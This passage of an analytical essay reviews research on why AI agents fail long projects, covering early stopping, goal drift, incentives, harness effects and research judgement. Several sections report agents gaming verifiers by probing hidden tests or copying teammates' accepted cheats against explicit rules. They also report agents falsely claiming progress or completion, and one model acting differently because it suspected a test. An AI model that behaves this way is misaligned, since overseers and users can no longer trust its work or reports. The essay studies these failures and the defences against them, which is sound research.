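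Models differed greatly. On the largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave half of its failed answers with at least 96% of the allowance unused, while Grok 4.6 still completed 73% of its goals on average. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports that another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, often marked its task complete early in the run. The harness also matters. Results differed substantially when Liu and colleagues ran 50 of the finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, so early stopping isn't a fixed trait even for one model.

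The agents handled setbacks better. After a check rejected a piece of work, they eventually got it right in 89% of cases on the smallest tasks and 74% on the largest. They abandoned it without another check in only 5% and 10% of cases, respectively. Like the engineers in Cantrill's stories, who kept trying through repeated failures, these agents usually tried again. They were more prone to announce that the whole job was finished when most of it wasn't than to give up after a setback.

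### Loops that go nowhere

An agent can also keep going without getting anywhere. In a study from July 2026, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent could not reach calculated how many visitors from a fixed group would sign up. The agent made six changes per run, and one of three evaluators decided whether to keep each change:

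- The agent's own report that it had made an improvement.
- A stronger model that read the pages, the change and its own past verdicts, but never saw the number of sign-ups.
- An outside evaluator that kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. In one run where the agent judged its own work, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 as it removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the landing page. The agent then added testimonials and other standard marketing touches and reported each as progress, but sign-ups ended at 91.

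On average, the self-judging runs peaked at 95 sign-ups and finished at 77. Runs with the stronger model as judge finished at 87, because 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Runs with the outside evaluator finished at 113. That evaluator could not accept a harmful change by design, so part of its advantage was guaranteed. Each kind of evaluator had only three runs, and Park and Choi changed their main measure after registering it. The original measure counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, so it missed the harmful ones and gave all three evaluators a perfect record.

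A second task makes the result more convincing. Success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check by reading the pages, such as having exactly three sign-up steps. The stronger model no longer made mistakes, but the self-judging agent still accepted useless changes half the time. The judge had struggled on the first task because it lacked evidence, and a cleverer judge would probably have struggled too. The agent didn't lack persistence, since in the run that ended at 91 it would have done better to stop after three changes.

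Park and Choi got the idea from a real web service where an agent had worked in a loop for six weeks. The loop approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, mostly for producing new analysis, while sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Once an outside check required real results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is a single anonymous case, but it shows how an agent that is making no progress can substitute an easier task, writing about how to attract users, for the much harder one of attracting them.

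### Taking the easier task

The clearest kind of substitution is reward hacking, which means satisfying the verifier without doing the intended work. Carlini's compiler did something similar when it relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux, although he disclosed this. Desai and colleagues searched all 1,300 of their *SWE-Marathon* runs for reward hacking, using a language model to rate how suspicious each record looked. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent at least tried a shortcut, such as probing the hidden tests or opening a file that contained a solution. In 10.2%, it submitted work that relied on a shortcut, but none of these submissions earned credit. The true rates may be higher, because the search could find only shortcuts that left a trace.

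GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The agents faced a situation about as close to ordinary temptation as a benchmark gets, because they had hours of difficult work to do and a shortcut might have been an easier way to pass the verifier.

An agent's teammates can make the temptation stronger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent had to either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. In many of the experiments, agents could first open a record of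 their teammates' submissions, where an automatic check had labelled each one accepted or rejected.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table lists its results from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates and no cheat | 7% |
| No cheat, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
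| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning about it | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The 94% figure describes only one model. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

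Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission, and they often gave it as their reason, with remarks such as "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The cheat also shows them a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats marked as rejected in the record. The first explanation closely resembles Holton's shift in judgment, since the agent has come to think that the rule doesn't really apply. This is harder to defend as a reasonable conclusion about what its employers wanted when the instructions explicitly forbid the cheat and another model, given the same instructions and record, refuses every time.

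In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' code, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Drifting from the goal

In the first systematic study of drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made an agent the manager of an investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of its holdings. As it traded, it received emails and news stories that encouraged it to pursue profit, but no explicit instruction to change its goal. In other runs, the assigned goal was profit and the pressure was towards low emissions. Drift scores ranged from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With a plainly worded instruction, the four models tested scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93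 when it was profit. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

Returning to a goal after a detour was harder. When the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then go back to cutting emissions, GPT-4o mini drifted badly after a detour of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the emissions goal almost perfectly after a detour of 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

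*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under the same pressure for 30 steps and found practically no drift. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before they answer resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. This matters in engineering because agents constantly take over one another's half-finished work.

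The most relevant evidence for engineering is *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, November 2026), in which agents built browser games from an empty folder. A typical build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours and around a thousand calls to the model. A language model then reviewed actions from every quarter of each build and judged that 96% to 100% of them still served the task, depending on the agent. None of the agents gradually lost track of the game. On the largest games, Kimi K3 did worst in the first quarter, when it sometimes wrote code after being told only to plan.

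How the agents checked their work separated good games from bad. Kimi K3 spent 64% of its debugging on code checks that never displayed the game, while OpenAI's two models spent about 90% on building the whole game and trying it in a browser. Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra on tests of the game's rules, but human players preferred Astra's games by a wide margin. Kimi K3 stayed on the task but tended to choose the easier check, which may be a mild form of substitution that a measure of drift would miss.

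### Whether "willpower" only renames the faults

One could object that the word "willpower" adds nothing here. An agent that loses a requirement when its harness condenses the conversation has a memory fault, and one that games a test has a training fault. Calling either fault weak will suggests an inner struggle that never took place.

Memory loss explains some failures. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 project constraints, such as a retry limit of 7 where 3 might seem natural. After three rounds of summarising, 46% of the constraints survived. An agent that sets the limit to 3 because it has lost the constraint hasn't given in to temptation. But GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after its 11 pages before the harness had condensed anything, and Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions throughout tasks of at most 20 tool requests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey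 of long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear link to how full the context window was.

Length alone doesn't seem to cause drift either. Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift increased when they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense. This suggests that agents tend to copy whatever they appear to have been doing, though most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

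Training is a more plausible explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were both leading models of the same period, so the difference between 0.5% and 26% in submitted shortcuts probably reflects how their developers trained them. But a habit that comes from training may still count as willpower. We still credit adults with willpower when their parents and teachers trained them to finish what they start.

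The objection is stronger if it concerns prediction. If willpower were a single trait in agents, a model that resisted one temptation should usually resist the others. The results are mixed. GPT-5.5 in Codex had both the highest share of early stops among its *SWE-Marathon* failures, 15%, and a high share of cheating, 24%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was the best at resisting drift, while later OpenAI models were among the quickest to take shortcuts. Claude models showed the reverse pattern. Sonnet 4.5 drifted in several of the experiments by Menon and colleagues, whereas the later Opus models hardly ever cheated. These comparisons are rough because they mix different versions and tasks, but they give little reason to believe in a single underlying trait. It is fair to say that an agent that quits after 11 pages lacks willpower, but that description doesn't help much in predicting what it will do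 next.

The nearest thing to human weakness of will is an agent that can identify its goal but doesn't act on it. GPT-4o mini didn't show this, because after drifting it usually named the wrong goal when asked. Several of the newer models did show it when they took over a run that had already drifted. They identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The wording of the task was part of the problem, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully once the instructions made explicit that existing holdings counted too.

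### What does the work of deadlines and colleagues

People seldom rely on willpower alone. They agree to deadlines, leave the phone in another room and ask colleagues to review their work. Agents can get similar help, and the same experiments give some idea of how well it works.

Tests can make shortcuts worthless. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had people and an adversarial agent look for ways to cheat on it. Their defences caught all 132 shortcuts that agents submitted. The agents still tried to cheat, so the tests protected the result but did not improve the agents' habits. Tests also have to measure the right thing, as the games show.

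In Vaid's experiments, agents were less likely to repeat an accepted cheat when they started in a fresh context. Of the agents that had seen the cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. But a fresh agent also starts without what the old one learned, so requirements need to be in a file that is never summarised, much as Carlini's agents started each session from the code and the progress notes. The handover also has to leave out the bad example, because the models that inherited GPT-4o mini's whole transcript picked up much of its drift.

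Reviewers help most when they act early. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, yet a third of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Warnings from honest teammates worked if they came before the cheat was accepted. With one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. A reviewer also needs to see results, but doesn't have to explain much. When Park and Choi's outside evaluator told the agent only whether a change had been kept, and not the number of sign-ups, the runs finished at 110 on average instead of 113.

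Researchers arranged all of this help, whereas a person can set her own deadline or ask a friend to check on her. This difference matters less in engineering than in dieting, because an engineer's deadlines and reviews usually come from her employer. Oxide's engineers also had one another's support, and Cantrill gives teamwork part of the credit.

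## Telling a lack of motivation from a lack of ability

An agent that hands in 11 pages out of 81 may be lazy, or it may be unable to produce the other 70. A failure is motivational, in the functional sense, if the agent had the ability to succeed and didn't use it. As with LD, the brain-injured patient, only a test of the ability itself can show which explanation is right. Researchers have tried to test this in AI by comparing a model's work on a whole job with its ability on the parts, offering it rewards, calculating how far ordinary mistakes add up, or moving it to a different harness.

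### Measuring unused ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned the idea of unused ability into a number. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given, and calculate it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result that anything with the model's abilities could achieve. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are poor and the result is bad. A model that does no better than chance scores 0.

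Nobody can observe R* directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting each task into parts and testing the model on each part separately. The tasks took place in a text simulation of toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%, and the prompt explained that repeating them would help. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added its errors from that test to the true heights in the tower task to work out which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured as carefully there.

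For example, with five blocks to choose from, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring errors would lower that height by half a centimetre, R* is 17 cm. If its actual towers average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.6.

Other tasks needed more thought or more action. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which meant comparing many arrangements. In another, it also had to build the towers while the simulation replaced about a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these difficulties with the noisy measurements.

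Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring heights was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and carried on without them. Because the model had the ability and apparently knew what to do, this run is better evidence of a motivational failure than any of the scores.

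Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the prompt told it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when the prompt told it that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, its towers were shorter than its measuring ability predicted.

The measure depends on some assumptions. If a model is as careless on the parts as on the whole, R* comes out too low and the model looks more goal-directed than it is. The model also has to see how the parts fit together, or a failure of planning will look like a failure of effort. Judging from the records, the models nearly always saw this, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Finally, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may then be pursuing that second goal, much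 as people weigh most of their goals against saving energy.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This makes goal-directedness look like a stable trait, whereas models that resisted one of the temptations in the previous section often gave in to another. The results may be more consistent here because all of these tasks involve stacking blocks. The scores are also out of date, because today's leading models all reason at length before answering. Everitt and colleagues left out models of this kind because they kept making up the simulation's replies.

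A score based on behaviour alone also can't distinguish an agent that neglects its goal from one that has lost track of where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined a model's internal activity as well as its moves. They had a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid towards a goal square. They also trained probes, small programs that read information from this activity, to recover where the model placed itself and the goal. The model had a coarse map of the grid, and its moves broadly fitted that map. Some of its wrong turns therefore probably came from a faulty map, which is a failure of ability. Others look more like distraction. When the researchers put a key in the grid but no door for it to open, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of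 its wasteful moves took it closer to the key. This method would be much harder to apply to engineering, because a half-built compiler has no simple map for a probe to recover.

### Tips, threats and requests to try harder

If a person's work improves when someone offers a bonus, the earlier work was probably not their best. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested whether incentives would improve the answers of five models. They promised tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. The models answered each of 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times under every prompt.

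Neither tips nor threats made a meaningful difference overall. A story about a mother who needed cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 percentage points, but it had no comparable effect on the other models. An email threatening to shut the model down lowered some scores because the models discussed the email instead of answering the question. Results on individual questions rose or fell by as much as 36 points, but chance could account for many of these changes because each question had 25 attempts.

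*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for 23 newer models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. The models were right 68.6% of the time when promised 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no pay. Belotti and colleagues argue that models have no "effort margin" because each request sets off a fixed computation, so a model always works as hard as it can.

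These experiments weren't well suited to finding unused ability. The models already did almost perfectly on four of the eight economics tasks, and trying harder doesn't help much with a science question if you don't know the science. The promises of money were also empty, since a model can't receive it. As for the explanation, producing one token does take a roughly fixed amount of computing, but models vary in how many tokens they spend on a problem, and agents vary in how often they run a test or measure a block. So they can put in more or less effort, and Everitt and colleagues had already seen models do this.

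Zhou and Ackerman (2026) designed a better test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. Each model's choices were consistent enough to predict about 94% of its further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and incident reports, which explain what went wrong with a computer system. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman promised that if the model's text won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promises.

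Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect better work. The table shows the share of comparisons that the text in the first column won, and 50% means no difference.

| Text written with | Compared with | All four tasks | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of an outcome the model ranked high | A promise of one it ranked low | 51.2% | 52.7% |
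| A statement that the model is "world-class" at the task | A statement that it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 55.1% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| A promise to fund a harmful cause | No promise | 40.5% | 46.9% |

A direct request for effort produced better work, so the models clearly hadn't been doing their best before. Promising them something they consistently preferred didn't improve their work. Length may explain part of the gain from asking, because the request made incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer ones. But the texts also improved in other ways, such as by proposing more concrete repairs.

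It seems easier to lower a model's effort than to raise it. The texts for harmful causes were worse than those written with no cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five older models there was no point in trying hard, and all five gave shorter and worse answers. Encouragement helped only some of them. The models also rated their own motivation for each task, and these ratings correlated modestly (0.33 to 0.41) with the quality of the work. But that could reflect ability as easily as motivation, because a model may rate its motivation higher on tasks it does well.

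There is some evidence that preferences matter more when a model acts than when it writes. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. An engineering agent's work is more like completing a transfer than entering an essay competition, so the null results may not carry over to it.

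All this suggests an easy check, which is to rerun a failed project with an instruction to take more care. If the agent repeatedly fails without the instruction and succeeds with it, it probably had ability it wasn't using. The repeated trials matter because small changes of wording can produce dramatically different results for reasons unrelated to effort, as Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*. A second failure is inconclusive, because the agent may lack the ability or may have a motivational problem that an instruction can't fix. If an instruction does fix the problem, the missing motivation is hardly a serious obstacle to engineering.

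### How small errors add up

An agent that never slackens can still fail often on long projects. If a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance. Someone who saw only whether each project was finished might conclude that the first agent gives up on most long projects and the second perseveres, when they differ only in how often they make mistakes. Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which improves their chances.

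Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to allow for this effect. Researchers would test an agent on each stage of a project separately, starting from a correct version of all the earlier work. Multiplying the success rates for the stages gives a predicted success rate for the whole project. The researchers would then have the agent do the project from start to finish and calculate

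residual = ln(predicted success rate / actual success rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A residual of zero means that ordinary errors account for the whole failure rate. A positive one means that the agent did worse on the long job than its performance on the stages would suggest.

In their example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. Its predicted chance of completing all four is 0.8 to the power of 4, or 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is the natural logarithm of 41/10, about 1.4. The residual can also be negative, for instance if the agent learns something from the early repairs that helps with the later ones.

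Of the studies that Peng and colleagues review, two benchmarks come close to carrying out the whole procedure, but none does so fully. ChainSWE has 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains, so that each repair builds on the previous ones. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on pieces of a project attempted separately, but at most 38% when they worked through a project continuously. Both pairs of figures show that agents do worse on the same work when it comes in the middle of a long job. Neither pair gives a residual, because nobody has multiplied the separate results together along each chain.

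A residual can have several causes. The agent's earlier mistakes may have damaged the code, the long record of its work may have distracted it, it may have forgotten the goal or skipped a check, or its effort may have faded. Fading effort isn't a good explanation for the ChainSWE results. The researchers kept each bug at the same place in the chain and replaced only the agent's earlier changes with correct ones, so bad code from earlier repairs is enough to explain the residual. Of the 663 failures on later bugs in one set of runs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when they started from correct code. Most of the other 345 were probably beyond the systems' ability even with correct code.

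The gap that Everitt and colleagues measured is also a residual, the difference between a model's actual result and the result predicted from the parts. They called it a lack of goal-directedness after ruling out one other explanation, that the larger tasks involve longer text. By Peng and colleagues' reasoning, ruling out one alternative isn't enough to establish the cause. The count of measurements strengthens the case for a lack of motivation because it shows exactly what the models left undone. Similar evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol handed in its 11 pages with 1,543 tool requests unused.

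### The same model in a different harness

Changing a model's harness doesn't change the model itself, so if it then does better, it already had the potential and the old harness failed to bring it out. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 97.7% with its provider's own. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have blamed the model for errors that a better harness could prevent.

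It is harder to tell what the better harness supplied. Zhong and Zhu suggest adding support in stages while keeping the model, the task and the code the same. At the first level, the agent gets only the task and the project's files. The second adds a list of tools and test commands. The third adds notes on the project and a file for tracking progress, and the last adds procedures for reproducing a bug, diagnosing it and proving that the repair works. They sort failures into eight kinds, including missing context, unusable feedback and faulty reasoning by the model. None of the eight is a lack of motivation. If an agent declares success without running the tests, this scheme classes that as a verification failure, whether the agent forgot, didn't know how or didn't bother.

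Harness comparisons alone can't separate motivation from memory, because a feature that improves results may be helping with either. The progress file makes up for poor memory by recording what the agent has already done. It also lists what remains, and an agent that sees ten unfinished items is less likely to stop. Similarly, a restart loop sends the agent back to work and also clears out a cluttered conversation.

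Even when a failure obviously involves memory, its cause can be unclear. Peng and colleagues report that in *SWE-Marathon*, none of the 71 runs in which the harness condensed the conversation succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have destroyed something the agent needed, but a run that is already going badly also tends to go on longer and fill up its context window, which makes condensing more likely.

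To learn more, researchers have to change one thing at a time. The *Beyond Final Scores* experiments did this by giving agents memory in one trial and a reminder to try larger changes in another. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, came closer to changing effort alone. They had Claude Opus 5.0 design a series of machine-learning experiments, and built a version of the harness that made the model keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

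The new harness gave the model no extra facts, but it changed how the model worked. The model wrote down predictions before seeing results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment, and read much more widely. It used its experimental computing time about 1.38 times as efficiently as before, at 53% more total cost. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may not be real. If it is, one explanation is that the model had been stopping its thinking too early. But extra time to think may help without any change in motivation, as it may for a student given an extra hour in an exam.

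### Whether judgement is what is missing

Another explanation for failed projects is that agents can't tell which of their ideas are worth pursuing, even when a loop makes them persistent enough. This would account for the agent that kept adding marketing touches to a website after sign-ups had started to fall. It also fits METR's finding in November that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful.

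*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, is the best test of this explanation so far. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark covers the last two. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the code, runs it and reports back, so the tested model's programming skill hardly matters. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data and training language models. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

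The researchers also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and computing time, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

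Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. Efficiency among leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts was doubling more slowly, every 14.6 months.

This is strong evidence that AI has some engineering judgement. When someone has chosen the problem and there is a reliable score, the best models are now better than experts at deciding what to try next. Oxide's engineers also had to decide what to try next with their processor, but they had no score that rose as they got closer to a solution.

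Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. It usually responded sensibly, by building its own test from public data that it guessed would be similar. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this harder version, so they might have struggled as well.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This looks like poor judgement, but it could be the same failing as Gemini 1.5 Pro's with its blocks. A researcher could find out by asking Fable whether one run is enough to trust a small improvement. If it answers no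 but still doesn't repeat the experiment, the problem isn't poor judgement.

The models' and experts' solutions did not differ in originality. A model-based reviewer classified 540 of the models' submitted solutions and found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the experts' solutions. Most of the experts combined published techniques, as the models did in their more efficient runs.

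*TasteVal* does not cover the choice of problem. Judgement may still be a serious weakness there, and METR's result suggests that it was in November. The evidence that AI lacks judgement is now weak for designing and building, and stronger for choosing what to build and deciding whether the result is worth having.

### Fable 5.2's vending-machine business

*TasteVal* also includes a failure unrelated to ability. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn sensibly treated those results as missing instead of scoring them as zero. Disposition is harder to identify as the cause when a model accepts a task and then does it badly.

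This may have happened to Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to end a year with as much money as possible. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that Fable did poorly. According to its account in thezvi, the model recognised the test and knew that Andon Labs publishes cases of misbehaviour. When suppliers collapsed or customers complained, it thought these events were staged to test it, and it suspected traps and fake trading partners. It took far less financial risk than other models and placed small orders without bulk discounts, which Andon Labs thinks partly explains the result. It also paid 40% more for its stock and struggled with memory.

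The small orders look like unused ability. A model that can lead 1,000 agents through a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can presumably work out that buying in bulk is cheaper. The memory trouble is more likely a lack of ability. The high prices could be either, because Fable may be a poor negotiator or may have avoided bargaining hard in front of people it thought were examiners.

Several critics quoted in the newsletter blame the test. They point out that Fable was right to suspect it was being tested, and that the prompt misled it by saying that only its bank balance would count. If so, its caution was reasonable. Mowshowitz adds that part of the challenge is to work out how the simulated market differs from a real one and exploit the differences, which would again be a matter of ability.

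Andon Labs could separate these explanations by running the same business in a form that Fable doesn't recognise. If Fable then placed larger orders but still overpaid, suspicion would explain the earlier small orders, and poor negotiating would explain the high prices. Either way, Fable's caution doesn't fit the claim that AI fails because it wants nothing. In the functional sense, it seems to have wanted to avoid misbehaving, or being caught at it, more than it wanted to make money.

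## Desire: whether long projects require wanting something

Saying that Fable wanted to stay out of trouble assumes that wanting consists in how a system behaves, and many philosophers would disagree. Someone who desires a cup of tea tends to make one, likes the thought of it, minds not having it and keeps coming back to the idea. Everyone accepts these as signs of desire, but philosophers disagree about which of them is the desire itself and which merely tend to come with it. The question seldom matters for people, who usually show all the signs together, but an AI agent may show some without the others.

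### What desire is

Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, distinguishes three main views of what is essential to a desire: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, or that it involves a kind of learning. These views have quite different implications for whether an agent that pursues a goal someone else assigned desires that goal.

The action theory is the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the condition about belief, a woman who stutters would count as desiring to stutter, simply because she tends to do it. Carlini's agents therefore desired a working C compiler, if the test results they read and the notes they kept can stand in for beliefs. They acted on this information, and acted differently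 when it changed.

Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, object that judging something to be good or obligatory can also move a person to act, without any desire for it. An agent with an assigned goal might then resemble a juror who turns up only because of a summons. Since the juror still turns up, the objection makes little difference to whether the work gets done.

According to the pleasure theory, to desire something is to be disposed to enjoy it when it seems to come about and to dislike it when it seems not to. Galen Strawson defends a version of this theory and argues that creatures with no disposition to act could still have desires if some things would please them. An AI agent, by contrast, may act without feeling anything. If so, then on this theory it can finish a compiler without desiring one, and long projects don't require desire. If agents do feel pleasure, we still can't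 tell that from the finished compiler.

Schroeder favours the learning theory, which develops an idea of Fred Dretske's. On this theory, to desire something is to use a representation of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that Schroeder locates in the brain's dopamine system. Action and pleasure are only the usual effects of desire. Developers use rewards to train a model, but the model's stored numbers normally stay fixed while it works on a user's project, so a goal given in a prompt drives no such learning. The theory therefore implies that Carlini's agents pursued their compiler without desiring it. If there was any desire, it belonged to the earlier training process and was for whatever that process rewarded.

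On mixed theories, a desire is anything with enough of the familiar features, and an AI agent would be a borderline case of having one. But only the action theory defines desire in terms of getting things done, so it best fits the claim that long projects require desire. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt something close to this theory in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book. They say an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything.

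### Soares's argument

In 2023 Soares pointed out that the language models of the time were bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that they didn't behave much as though they wanted anything. He argued that these were more or less the same fact.

1. A long project in the real world meets obstacles that nobody can list beforehand.
2. So nobody can write out the whole plan in advance. Whoever carries out the project has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and head for the same outcome again.
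3. Anything that keeps reaching one outcome, from many starting points and past many kinds of obstacle, wants that outcome in the behaviourist sense, which considers only behaviour.
4. So an AI that can finish long projects wants something in that sense.

The first premise is hard to dispute after Oxide's experience with its processor. The second follows partly from arithmetic. If a project has 20 points at which a test could come out in any of three ways, a complete plan would need 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. An engineer who waits for each result has to think about only the branch she is on, but she also has to keep the same goal throughout. The agent that spent six weeks writing analyses of a website, instead of attracting users to it, was persistent, but it had replaced its goal with an easier one.

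The third premise is a definition, so the conclusion is nearly true by definition, as Soares said. The definition can still be useful if it marks a real difference, and *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, tries to show that it does. A rock rolling downhill stops in the first hollow, so it doesn't want to reach the bottom. A thermostat keeps a house within a range of temperatures, which is a little like wanting, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

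The next step up is a digger wasp that drags a cricket to its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, one wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and she did this 40 times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. The second wasp seems to want the cricket in the burrow, whereas the first seems to be following a fixed series of steps.

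By this standard, the *SWE-Marathon* agent that kept repeating one tool request showed less desire than a wasp does. The agents on the second Fermat proof showed much more, because they put the hardest statements aside and came back to them later.

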